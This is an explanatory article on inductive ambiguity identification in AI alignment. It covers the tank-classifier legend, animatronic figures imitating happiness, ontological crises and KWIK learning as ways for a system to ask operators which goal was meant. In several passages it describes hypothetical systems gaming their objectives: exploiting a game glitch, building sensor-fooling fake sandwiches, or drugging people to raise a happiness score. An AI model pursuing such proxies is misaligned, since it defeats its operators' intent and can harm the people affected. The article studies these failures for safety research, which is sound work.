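# Getting an AI system to ask which goal was meant

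## Why examples leave a goal open

Inductive ambiguity identification is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. A person teaching a system a goal typically shows it examples of good and bad results. The examples fit the goal the teacher had in mind, but they usually fit other goals too, and the teacher might hate some of those. Researchers want a system that detects this ambiguity and asks which goal the teacher meant before it acts on a guess.

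The problem belongs to value learning, which means building a system that learns what to pursue from examples, feedback or behaviour, because nobody has a complete formula to give it. Dewey (2011) gave an early definition of such systems in *Learning What to Value*. The usual argument for learning a goal instead of writing it down is an analogy with vision. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) points out that writing a rule by hand to recognise a cat in a video is difficult if not impossible. Programmers instead train a recogniser on labelled pictures. Similarly, a value learner would train on possible states of the world that people have rated, and learn to rate the ones that nobody has.

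Examples can leave a goal open even when the goal has nothing to do with ethics. Suppose a person wants an AI system to give Sally a strawberry, meaning a real, edible one and not a plastic one. This idea of the desired outcome is the goal concept. A concept sorts states of the world into instances and non-instances, sharply or by degrees, and a goal concept picks out the states that the system should try to bring about. To convey the goal concept, the person holds real strawberries up to the system's webcam. These are also all things that look like strawberries on camera, a category that includes plastic strawberries. The examples fit both concepts, so a system that learned only from them could end up with either.

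The person knows what they mean, but it is hard to convey that to the system. This problem doesn't depend on philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is, or on side effects such as the system robbing someone to get one.

When the available data do not settle which conclusion to draw, philosophers of science call the problem underdetermination. Sterkenburg (2025), discussing an argument by Johnson, describes it as a problem that machine learning shares with scientific inference. Resolving it takes either more information or an assumption about which conclusions are likelier. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) relies on an assumption to address what it calls the "value generalization problem". It assumes that human values have a rational structure, and proposes inferring a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour. Asking the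 person is a way to get more information.

### The tank classifier

In Soares's version of a favourite machine learning story about this, a team wanted an algorithm to tell whether a picture of woods had a tank hidden among the trees. They photographed the empty woods one day and the woods with tanks the next. The trained classifier did extremely well, even on photographs held back from training, but did poorly on new pictures. The first day had been sunny and the second cloudy, and the classifier had learned to tell the pictures apart by their brightness.

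The held-back photographs are the instructive part. Testing on unseen examples is the standard check for a system that has merely memorised its training set. Here it caught nothing, since the held-back pictures came from the same two days. There are four possible combinations of tank and weather, and the team had photographed two of them:

| Photograph | In the data? | Rule "contains a tank" | Rule "is a dim picture" |
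|---|---|---|---|
| Empty woods, sunny | Yes | No | No |
| Tanks, cloudy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty woods, cloudy | No | No | Yes |
| Tanks, sunny | No | Yes | No |

The two rules agree on all the pictures in the data but can disagree on others. A thousand more pictures from the same two days would not help choose between them, but one correctly labelled picture of a tank in sunshine would rule out the brightness rule. This is an inductive ambiguity, meaning that the data fit two or more substantially different concepts.

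The tank story probably never happened, and its tellings disagree. Soares cites a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, but in their text the tanks appear on the sunny day and the empty woods on the cloudy one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) cites the same article for a classifier that had to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The blogger Jeff Kaufman looked for the original experiment and found a promising candidate in a much-reused collection of images, but he had to discard it because the story was already in print in 1992. In *Detecting Tanks*, written as jefftk, he quotes the Dreyfus article, which calls the episode a "legend".

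The most thorough search, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, collects tellings from several decades, including one with NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks, one with real tanks and plywood cutouts, and one where the giveaway was how the film was developed. Nobody who tells the story supplies a primary source. Gwern did find a real project from the early 1960s, in which Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper mentions no such failure, and their group's image processing removed absolute brightness. Separately, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank detection at around that time, where he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever confirmed this.

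Gwern guesses that Fredkin asked his question at a talk on Kanal and Randall's work, and that people later repeated it as a statement. The Army had classified the project's final reports, so no rebuttal followed. The link between Fredkin's question and that work is conjecture, but the missing source is harder to explain away, and Gwern concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told".

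Some smaller cases are better attested. Taylor and colleagues relay an account from the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to identify bugs on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate because the laboratory had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the size of the air bubbles varied with the day, so it could identify a bug from the bubbles. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, recalled a friend's machine that could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to separate the two sets.

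Gwern also thinks the story exaggerates the danger for modern image classifiers. Engineers now routinely brighten, darken and crop their training pictures at random, which makes brightness useless as a shortcut, and they train on huge collections from many cameras and places. In a 2011 comparison that Gwern cites, a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when the researchers moved it from one image collection to another, which is a real loss but not a total failure. Gwern seems right about photographs, but varying the brightness works because the engineer already knows that brightness has nothing to do with tanks. Nobody has a list of what does and doesn't matter for a goal as broad as human welfare.

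### Happy people and animatronic figures

In Soares's own example, programmers train a system on real cases of happy human beings, which they rate highly, and real cases of pointless human suffering, which they rate poorly. Every label is correct, but the simplest rule that fits them may still be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are of great value. A system that learned this rule might build animatronic figures that imitate happiness.

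In terms of the tank table, the missing row is something that looks human and says it is happy but has no mind. Soares finds it entirely plausible that a programmer would leave this row out, because it is too obvious to think of. People do not normally have to explain that a cheerful mechanical doll is no substitute for a cheerful person.

The example comes from a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. He suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system to bring about as many of those emotions as possible. Soares replies that the easiest way to trigger such a recogniser repeatedly is to mass-produce animatronic figures. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

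A system clever enough to build convincing androids would probably also know that people don't want them, but Soares argues that knowing what somebody intended is different from being motivated by it. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because this led to reproduction, yet people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. The system's designers therefore have to build it to pursue their intentions as well as understand them.

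This example shows that understanding is not enough. It also shows that the programmers cannot tell from the ratings alone which rule the system has learned, because systems with the right rule and the wrong rule would give identical scores to everything in the training set. It doesn't show that a real system would learn the animatronics rule. Soares reports no experiment, and which rule is simplest depends on the concepts the learner already has. For a system with a rich concept of a person, "happy people" might well be the more natural reading.

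### What a stronger optimiser does with the gap

For a weak system, it might hardly matter whether the rule is about happy people or about the appearance of happiness. If the system can only choose between telling a joke and playing some music, it will cheer people up under either rule. In ordinary life, nearly everything that shows human happiness is a human, so both rules lead to the same actions.

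A more capable system can reach outcomes that satisfy one goal consistent with the examples but not another, and maximising its objective (the score it is built to increase) can push it towards them. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes a system whose objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad for them.

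Variables compete for resources, so the system can raise its score by changing a variable that isn't scored. Soares describes three variables: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Only the number counts towards the score. Say the system has a fixed mass of material *M* and each object has mass *s*, so its score is the number it can make, *N* = *M*/*s*. The objective doesn't include mass, but halving *s* doubles the score, so the best plan makes each object as small as possible. The material in one 70-kilogram person could make ten thousand seven-gram devices. Average moral worth also drops sharply, because the smallest things that can mimic outward signs of emotion have little of it.

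Soares compares this to linear programming, a branch of mathematics in which the best solution is at a corner of the space of possibilities. Human experience so far covers a small region of that space, and a strong search ends at a corner outside that region.

Patching the objective helps less than one might hope. If the objective requires that the emotions come from actual humans, the system may drug them. If drugs are also forbidden, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each patch blocks one way to raise the count, but the system is still maximising the count.

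Taylor and colleagues describe the same effect in a video game. A system rewarded for its score may find a glitch that yields enormous scores and exploit it instead of playing the game as the programmers intended. A less able system would have missed the glitch, so greater capability can make the intended result less likely. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. Nobody had considered radio reception relevant, but the algorithm produced a design that used the printed tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

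The argument needs the premise that objectives leave out things that matter a great deal. To support it, Soares assumes, without defending it, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "fragility of value" thesis, which holds that failure along a single dimension could destroy nearly all of what people care about. A milder version of the argument does not need this thesis. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, says in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that anyone asked what they want from a self-driving car will answer "collision avoidance". A car that pursues only this drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. The answer left out comfort, which is the sort of thing people remember only when it is missing.

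One possible response is to build systems that do not optimise so hard. Soares calls this promising but sets it aside, and Taylor and colleagues list it as a separate research topic. The other response is to find the missing variables before the system acts.

### Asking about what the data leave out

A better training set would need examples covering every relevant dimension of human value. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda, that this is hard for the same reason that writing the values down is hard. In both cases, somebody has to think of all the dimensions first.

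Soares and Fallenstein therefore propose to give part of that work to the system. It should look for dimensions on which its training data give no information, and query its operators with questions whose answers rule out some of the candidate goals. They suggest queries that resemble the earlier training data but differ along the ambiguous dimension. In the example of the happy and suffering people, such a query might describe a smiling figure with only machinery inside and ask how good that outcome would be. In the tank example, the system would notice that one combination of tank and weather never occurs in its pictures and ask for a label. The operators would then only have to recognise that they don't want the animatronic figure when it is described to them, rather than foresee it themselves.

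A system that asks which goal was meant is much easier to describe than to build. Any data set leaves countless dimensions unspecified, and people would soon stop answering a system that asked at length about irrelevant ones, such as wind patterns, before it asked about relevant ones, such as brains.

The name for this problem changed over a couple of years. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein listed "Ambiguity Identification" as a technical problem: given a training set and a model of the world, find the dimensions that the data do not cover. Soares discussed it at more length in 2015 under the heading "Unforeseen Inductions". A workshop on ethics at IJCAI-16, an international AI conference, accepted a revised version of his paper, according to a 2016 update to MIRI's *New report* (2015). Taylor and colleagues then used the full phrase "inductive ambiguity identification" and credited it to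 Soares and Fallenstein, though the 2014 heading lacks "inductive". They define the task as training systems to detect cases that the training data leave highly under-determined and to notify people of them. They also note that Amodei and colleagues, in a 2016 survey of safety problems, had described nearly the same challenge in terms of robustness to a change in the kind of data a system encounters.

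Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of Taylor's co-authors, wrote about the problem in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He imagines a person who looks at the labelled tank photographs, sees several categories that somebody might mean, and asks, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" He doubts that the methods computer scientists already had for learning a concept from as few questions as possible address the same problem.

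## Several possible goals, or one goal with an uncertain edge

Yudkowsky doubts that existing query methods would ask the right questions. A standard query learner starts from one concept and asks about borderline cases to find its edge.

Suppose a tank classifier has learned that dim pictures show tanks. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the cloudy pictures are at 0.3 and the sunny ones at 0.8, so the cut-off must lie between them. The most efficient question is about the midpoint, because either answer halves the range. The learner generates a grey field of pixels at 0.55 and asks whether it shows a tank. The user, who doesn't know why it is asking, says no. The next field is at 0.425, and the answer is again no. After ten such answers, all of them true, the learner has narrowed the cut-off to within 0.0005, but it is still classifying pictures by brightness instead of by whether they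 show a tank.

Yudkowsky's imagined person would have asked which concept the teacher meant. Nothing would prompt the learner to ask about a picture of a tank in sunshine, because the picture's brightness of 0.8 is far from the cut-off and the learner is already confident that it shows no tank.

### What counts as a second goal

Data are inductively ambiguous between two goal concepts if both fit the data, a person could plausibly have meant either, and some situation within the system's reach is clearly an instance of one and clearly not of the other. If fitting the data were enough, cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 would also count, since both fit the tank photographs and they disagree about a picture at 0.5. The other two conditions separate this case from the choice between tanks and dimness.

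The word "clear" excludes the uncertain edge. A picture at 0.5 is close to the line under both cut-offs, whereas a tank in full sun is clearly a tank and clearly not a dim picture. Plausibility matters because otherwise every data set would be ambiguous. For example, "tanks, except on Tuesdays" also fits the photographs, but nobody would mean it.

Two broader terms from machine learning cover both several possible goals and a single goal with an unsettled cut-off. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses "task ambiguity" for training data that do not specify the intended behaviour on all possible inputs. For example, data containing only red squares and blue circles do not determine what to do with a blue square. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues,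 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data.

A feature that the data leave open may be irrelevant to the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which concerns robots that learn from people, sorts features into those the data already settle, those that matter but remain open, and those that are irrelevant. It directs the robot's questions at the second group.

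### When questions about the edge help

In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure in a simulation with two features. The correct label depended only on whether the first feature was positive. The second feature was irrelevant but strongly correlated with the first, so most of the data lay along a diagonal. They trained a support vector machine, which draws the line that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and treated points near the line as uncertain. The correlation tilted the line, leaving a large region where the classifier was confidently wrong and so never asked for labels there.

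But the tilt also makes some edge questions useful. Suppose the classifier adds the two features and predicts "positive" when the sum is above zero. For the point (1, −3) the sum is −2, so the classifier is confident and wrong. For (1, −1) the sum is zero, so it is uncertain and asks. The answer "positive" is evidence that the first feature matters more. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues use this effect. Their method averages uncertainty over all pictures from one source, such as a camera or a region, and favours sources with high averages, because the uncertainty of a single picture is unreliable.

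Tamkin's group found that asking about uncertain cases can work well. They used a collection of bird photographs in which 95% of landbirds appeared on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. A vision model pretrained on a large general image collection requested labels for the pictures it was least confident about. It picked birds on the wrong background far more often than chance. It needed only a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of a model that received labels for randomly chosen pictures. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, or did worse.

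The likely reason is that the pretrained model already represented bird type and background separately. Tamkin and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell the two apart far better using its internal features than using those of an untrained model. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against a learner that represents only one of the two. The bird collection also contained some mismatched pictures for the model to choose, while the tank photographs contained none, so a system would have had to construct the useful question itself.

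### Noise, unfamiliar inputs, vague words and indecision

A system can be unsure about Sally's strawberry even when there aren't two rival goals. For example, the person at the webcam might occasionally mislabel a fruit through inattention. The system can correct such mistakes by asking about the same fruit again. But even perfect labels would not settle whether the person meant real strawberries or things that look like them.

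Researchers call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers dispute this distinction. In their example, a learner has narrowed its options to two models, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree, which makes it maximal here. Others measure it by how many models remain, which makes it close to zero.

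Inductive ambiguity looks like this two-model case, and the disagreement measure suits it better. A common formula splits the total uncertainty about an answer into the average uncertainty within each model (noise) and the remainder (disagreement). In bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, it gives:

| What the learner believes | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
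| One rule is right, but it could equally be the one that gives "yes" or the one that gives "no" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer is a coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The learner's overall prediction is 50% in every row. A single answer removes all the uncertainty in the top row, but no answer helps predict the next toss in the coin-toss row. A confidence score alone can't distinguish these cases. The estimates of noise and disagreement that current methods produce are also hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

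An input can be unfamiliar without making the goal unclear. A system that has never seen a durian needn't ask about one if no plausible concept of a strawberry includes it, but it may need to ask about a plastic strawberry that looks entirely familiar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty about which label to give is a poor guide to whether an input is new. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. When the researchers tested 14 image models with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Even if the system did ask "cat or dog?" about the aeroplane, the answer would be useful only if the person could reply "neither".

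When a word is vague, the person has one concept with an uncertain edge. For example, a half-eaten strawberry is a borderline case on any reading of "a real strawberry". Questions about borderline cases are appropriate here, though the person may be deciding where the edge is for the first time when they answer.

A request can also leave out a detail that the person could easily supply. Kirchhof and colleagues call the result underspecification uncertainty, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as distinct from gaps in a model's knowledge. For example, a system asked to get a strawberry can look up which shop sells them, but only the person can tell it whether a plastic one would do.

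If the person hasn't decided which goal they want, they have no settled intention to report. Soares gives the example of operators who want a system to do what they would want if they had more knowledge and time to think. A question may prompt them to decide, but their answer could depend on how the system asks, so it would be a mistake to assume they had that goal all along.

### Goals that come apart later

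Some concepts differ in meaning but apply to the same things in practice. "A tank" and "a tank or a unicorn" are an example. No real system will encounter a unicorn, so choosing the wrong concept makes no difference. The definition doesn't count this as an ambiguity, and the system doesn't need to ask which concept was meant.

But it is hard to know in advance whether two concepts will always agree. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights). The models did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. This happened in every area they studied, including medical imaging and language processing.

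Two goals can also call for the same actions until the system learns to do something new. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. The training data fit "put food in the room" and "make the sensors and the person register food" equally well. As with the animatronic figures, the difference matters only once the system can make convincing fakes, such as an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person.

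The system must therefore consider situations it could bring about, as well as those it has already encountered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that how a system chooses actions can alter the situations it encounters, even when the rules of its environment stay fixed. Other people can also alter those situations. In another example from Taylor and colleagues, an army learns that a tank classifier is in use and starts disguising its tanks.

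The fake sandwich also limits which questions could help. If the system shows the person a photograph of it, they will label it as food because it looks like food, so the question has to describe what the object is made of.

### When the system's model of the world changes

A goal can become ambiguous when the system's own model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology (the set of things and states its model contains) and finds that its goal has no clear meaning in the new one.

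In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly still go to the right end, but allows that it might stop one step short. In the old model, "the right end" and "fourth from the left" were the same position. The agent couldn't have asked which one its programmer meant, because its model couldn't express the difference.

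De Blanc translates the goal automatically. His program searches for a mapping *φ* from new states to old ones under which each model predicts the other's movements and sensor readings as well as possible. It then gives each new state *s* the utility *U*(*φ*(*s*)), where *U* is the old utility function. In the best of ten runs, the new right end got a utility of 1 and every other position got 0.

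This result matches intuition, but it depends on the structure of the corridor and the agent's sensors, which can tell the ends from the middle. The program would have given the same answer if the programmer had wanted the agent in the fourth position because there was a door there. A good translation between models does not show which of two newly separate goals the person had in mind.

In the standard example, Soares describes programmers who label outcomes by the amount of diamond in them, measured as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The system then adopts nuclear physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If the system can't find any carbon atoms in its new model, it might lose its goal concept altogether and become indifferent between almost all outcomes.

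The ambiguity appears when the system tries to restore the concept. It could define carbon as any nucleus with six protons, or only as a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons. Both definitions fit the old labels, which didn't include neutron counts. But the definitions classify carbon-14 differently, because it has two extra neutrons, even though it forms the same kinds of chemical bonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* calls this an edge case, but it meets the definition of two goals because each reading gives a clear and opposite answer about whether carbon-14 is carbon.

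Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. Once people think of a mind as made of parts, they have to decide how to value an animal with only some of the parts of a human mind. Redefining "person" in terms of those parts settles a question of value, even if it looks like a technical update. The article therefore recommends that the AI ask the programmers about such ambiguities, especially where the readings lead to different plans, instead of optimising a weighted mixture of the readings.

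This could fail if the new model also makes it unclear who the programmers are. A system that had defined them as things made of carbon atoms might find only quantum fields. A commenter on the article objects that whatever method first taught the system what a programmer is should still work under the new physics. That is a good reply to this worry, but it doesn't remove the carbon-14 ambiguity, because both definitions would still fit the same labels after relearning. The problem could also arise without new physics, since according to the article, systems are likely to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds much earlier.

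### Is this the same problem as distribution shift?

Taylor and colleagues claim that the underlying technical challenge is the one that the survey *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls "robustness to distributional change". A model trains on inputs from one distribution, *p*₀, and then receives inputs from another, *p*\*. It should often perform well on *p*\*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

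The tank story fits this description, with two of the four combinations of tank and weather missing from training. A standard correction for shift would fail here. It gives each training example *x* the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that examples more common in deployment than in training count for more. For tanks in sunshine, *p*₀ is zero, so there are no training examples to reweight, and the missing label has to come from another source.

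*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) also favours a unified view and argues that methods for particular kinds of shift can serve particular safety goals. But either problem can occur without the other. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory chemicals in an office. It may understand that people want a clean, undamaged floor but not know what the chemicals do to carpet, and asking which goal was meant wouldn't tell it.

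Training data can also fit the wrong rule better than the right one. D'Amour's group discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that wasn't in the image, in which case the best predictor on the training data would use them. A system that kept only the best-fitting hypotheses would discard the rule that ignores ink, and would then have no ambiguity to ask about. D'Amour's group therefore distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between training and deployment.

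Ambiguity can also arise without any shift. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup and holds it at various heights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't show whether the person is indifferent to a feature such as height or just didn't pay attention to it. The robot can face this ambiguity in the same kitchen, with the same cup, at heights it has already seen.

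Taylor's group are right that the two problems overlap a lot, since both often require a system to notice that its training doesn't settle a case. But a detector for unfamiliar inputs would miss the cup, and even when it worked, it wouldn't tell the system what to ask. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that when a task has complex outputs, it may be unclear what to ask a person. A system that has identified two rival goals can ask about a situation where they would lead to different actions.

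## Detecting ambiguity by comparing hypotheses that fit the data

To detect ambiguity, a system needs at least two candidate goals to compare. It can keep a list of hypotheses, each a goal concept or reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) that the person might have in mind. It deletes every hypothesis that contradicts the data. If the remaining hypotheses classify a new case differently, the data don't settle that case, so the system asks the person about it.

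A system that keeps only one well-fitting hypothesis can't make this comparison, and it may never find out that it is wrong. For example, in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an agent repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths and has to find the one with the lowest cost. Each edge of the network has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent knows the features but not the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. On its first trip it takes the middle path, where four edges with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3 each and one edge with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, for a total of 13. The weights 1, 1 and 1 fit these costs perfectly. They also predict a cost of 14 for each of the other paths, so an agent that adopts them will always take the middle path, even though the top path costs 12.

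A more careful agent would work out which costs its data determine. The bottom path has an edge with features (0, 1, 1). Since this is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), the edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data, so the bottom path costs 14. The top path has edges with features (0, 0, 1), and no combination of the observed edges gives their cost, so the agent can tell that its data don't determine the cost of the top path.

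### The rules of KWIK learning

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a framework called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". It is a set of requirements that many different algorithms can meet. There is a set of possible inputs *X*, a set of possible outputs *Y*, and a hypothesis class *H*, which contains all the functions from *X* to *Y* that the learner is able to consider. One of these functions, *h*\*, is correct. An imagined opponent picks *h*\* and hides it from the learner. Each round then goes as follows:

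1. The opponent picks an input *x*, which can be as awkward as the opponent likes.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know".
3. A prediction must be within a distance *ε* of the correct output *h*\*(*x*). A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
4. After ⊥, the learner observes the correct output, possibly with some noise.

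The probability of a failed run must be at most *δ*. The number of times the learner outputs ⊥ must also stay below a limit *B*(*ε*, *δ*), however long the run lasts. Without this limit, a learner could meet the accuracy requirement by never predicting anything.

In value learning, the inputs are outcomes, the outputs are predictions of whether the person wants them, and outputting ⊥ means asking the person. The strict accuracy rule suits cases where one mistake about the goal could be disastrous. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees that a system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and cite KWIK as a precedent.

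Two older frameworks don't fully meet this need. In "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner gets a batch of labelled examples and must then do well on further examples from the same source. In mistake-bound learning, an opponent can pick the inputs, but the learner finds out the right answer by making mistakes. KWIK also lets an opponent pick the inputs, but it forbids mistakes. It includes an opponent because a system's own actions affect which inputs it meets, so there is no guarantee that later inputs will resemble earlier ones.

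Li and colleagues designed KWIK for exploration, where an agent often benefits from trying what it doesn't know. In the network example, the agent provisionally assumes that the unknown edges have zero cost, tries the top path, and discovers that it has the lowest total cost. It would be reckless to find out whether people want animatronic figures in the same way. The framework identifies the unknown cases, but its users have to decide whether the system should try them, avoid them or ask.

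### Why a finite list needs few questions

If the hypothesis class is finite and the answers contain no noise, a simple procedure called the enumeration algorithm meets all the requirements. It outputs ⊥ at most |*H*| − 1 times, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses.

The algorithm starts with every hypothesis in *H*. For each input *x*, it computes the output of every remaining hypothesis. If they all give the same output, it predicts that output. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥, receives the correct answer *y*, and deletes every hypothesis that did not output *y*.

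The correct hypothesis *h*\* matches every correct answer, so the algorithm never deletes it. When the remaining hypotheses agree, their prediction is correct because *h*\* is among them. When they disagree, their outputs can't all equal *y*, so each question removes at least one hypothesis. Since *h*\* always remains, the algorithm can remove at most |*H*| − 1 hypotheses, and it therefore asks at most that many questions.

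Suppose the tank system has three hypotheses: the person wants pictures with a tank, dim pictures, or pictures with a tank in dim light. All three fit the original photographs. The system then receives a picture of a tank in bright sunshine. The first hypothesis gives "yes" and the other two give "no", so the system asks. The person answers "yes", which leaves only the first hypothesis after one question, although the limit was two. If the person had answered "no", the system would have needed a second question, about empty woods under cloud, to separate "dim picture" from "tank in dim light".

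The limit can be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar has ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight. There are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

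### Classes that are too large to list

A learner can need few questions even when its hypothesis class is infinite. The network example has infinitely many possible weights, but with *d* features and no noise, the learner needs at most *d* answers. After that, it can compute every other cost from those it has seen.

Li and colleagues also show how to combine several such classes, which is useful when a system has to choose between different goals as well as fill in the details of each. Suppose each of *k* classes has its own KWIK algorithm that asks at most *B*ᵢ questions. A combined algorithm runs all of them and asks whenever one outputs ⊥ or two disagree. It then discards any algorithm whose prediction was wrong. It needs at most the sum of the *B*ᵢ plus *k* − 1 questions, because each disagreement eliminates at least one algorithm. For noiseless classes the limit is often lower, since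 one answer can serve several algorithms.

Their numerical example can be read as a heater learning a person's discomfort at different settings. In one class of hypotheses, discomfort is the distance from an ideal setting *c*, and in the other it follows a straight line. The system asks about settings 2 and 8, and the person reports discomforts of 2 and 4. The first class now implies an ideal setting of 4, while the second implies that discomfort rises by a third of a point per setting. Both fit the answers exactly, but at setting 1 the first predicts a discomfort of 3 and the second predicts 5/3, so the system asks about that setting too. The person reports 3, which eliminates the straight line. The first two answers were enough to fit each class, but the third was needed to decide between them. A system that had considered only straight lines would have turned the heater to its lowest setting.

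Noise greatly increases the number of answers needed. Li and colleagues show that (1/2*ε*²) ln(2/*δ*) independent answers are enough to estimate the probability of a "yes" answer to within *ε*, with a failure probability of at most *δ*. For an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence, this formula gives 185 answers about a single case. For weighted sums, their limit grows roughly as *d*³/*ε*⁴ with noisy answers, compared with *d* without noise.

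Some simple hypothesis classes can require many questions even without noise. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the requirement of certainty "excessively strong", because in the worst case a learner has to see 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is sure. Suppose outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no features and the person wants exactly one combination. Each "no" rules out only one of the 2²⁰ hypotheses, so a KWIK learner might ask 1,048,575 questions. A learner that was allowed one mistake could predict "no" every time and would be wrong only once, when the wanted combination came up.

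According to Taylor and colleagues, efficient KWIK algorithms were known in 2016 only for simple classes of hypotheses, such as small finite sets and weighted sums of a few features. Nobody can list all the settings of a neural network that fit its training data, so methods for neural networks train a few versions and compare them.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

Suppose the tank system now receives a picture, taken on a cloudy day, of an inflatable decoy. Armies use these to draw enemy fire. The system's first hypothesis recognises tanks by their shape, so it counts the decoy as a tank. The picture is also dim, so the other two hypotheses accept it as well:

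| Picture | Tank, judged by shape | Dim picture | Tank in dim light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty woods, sunny | No | No | No | All fit the data |
| Tank, cloudy | Yes | Yes | Yes | All fit the data |
| Tank, sunny | Yes | No | No | The system asks, and "yes" leaves the first |
| Inflatable decoy, cloudy | Yes | Yes | Yes | The system answers "tank" without asking, and is wrong |

The order in which the system sees the decoy and the tank in sunshine makes no difference. If the decoy comes first, all three hypotheses agree about it, and if the tank comes first, only one hypothesis is left when the system sees the decoy.

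The enumeration algorithm has worked as designed, but its guarantee doesn't apply. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that *h*\* is on the list from the start. Here the correct hypothesis is something like "contains a real tank, made of steel", which was never on the list. Li and colleagues require the limit on the number of questions to hold even when *h*\* is outside *H*, but they acknowledge that the predictions may then be wrong. A system could therefore stop asking within the limit and make wrong predictions with high confidence.

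The enumeration algorithm can detect that its list is inadequate if an answer contradicts every remaining hypothesis. But its own yes-or-no questions can never produce such an answer. It asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so either answer matches at least one of them. The decoy's label would expose the missing hypothesis, but the system never requests it.

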